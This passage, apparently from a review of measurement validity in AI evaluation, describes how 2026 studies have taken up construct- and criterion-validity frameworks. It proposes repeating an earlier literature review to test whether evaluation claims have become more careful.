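Researchers have begun to use these ideas. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to existing evaluations, but leaves out criterion validity because there are no established standards to compare the scores against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes construct validity one of its principles and warns about both of Messick's threats. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines an instrument in which one language model scores others on nine cognitive dimensions, rather than assuming that the instrument works because its theory is well motivated.

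These examples show that the frameworks have influenced people who study evaluation, but not that developers now make more careful claims. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes attention to construct validity in AI evaluation as limited. Bean and colleagues' review ends in 2024, before Wallach and Salaudeen published their frameworks, so it provides a baseline. Repeating it on papers from 2025 onwards would show whether more authors now test their interpretations, which a rise in completed checklists alone would not show.
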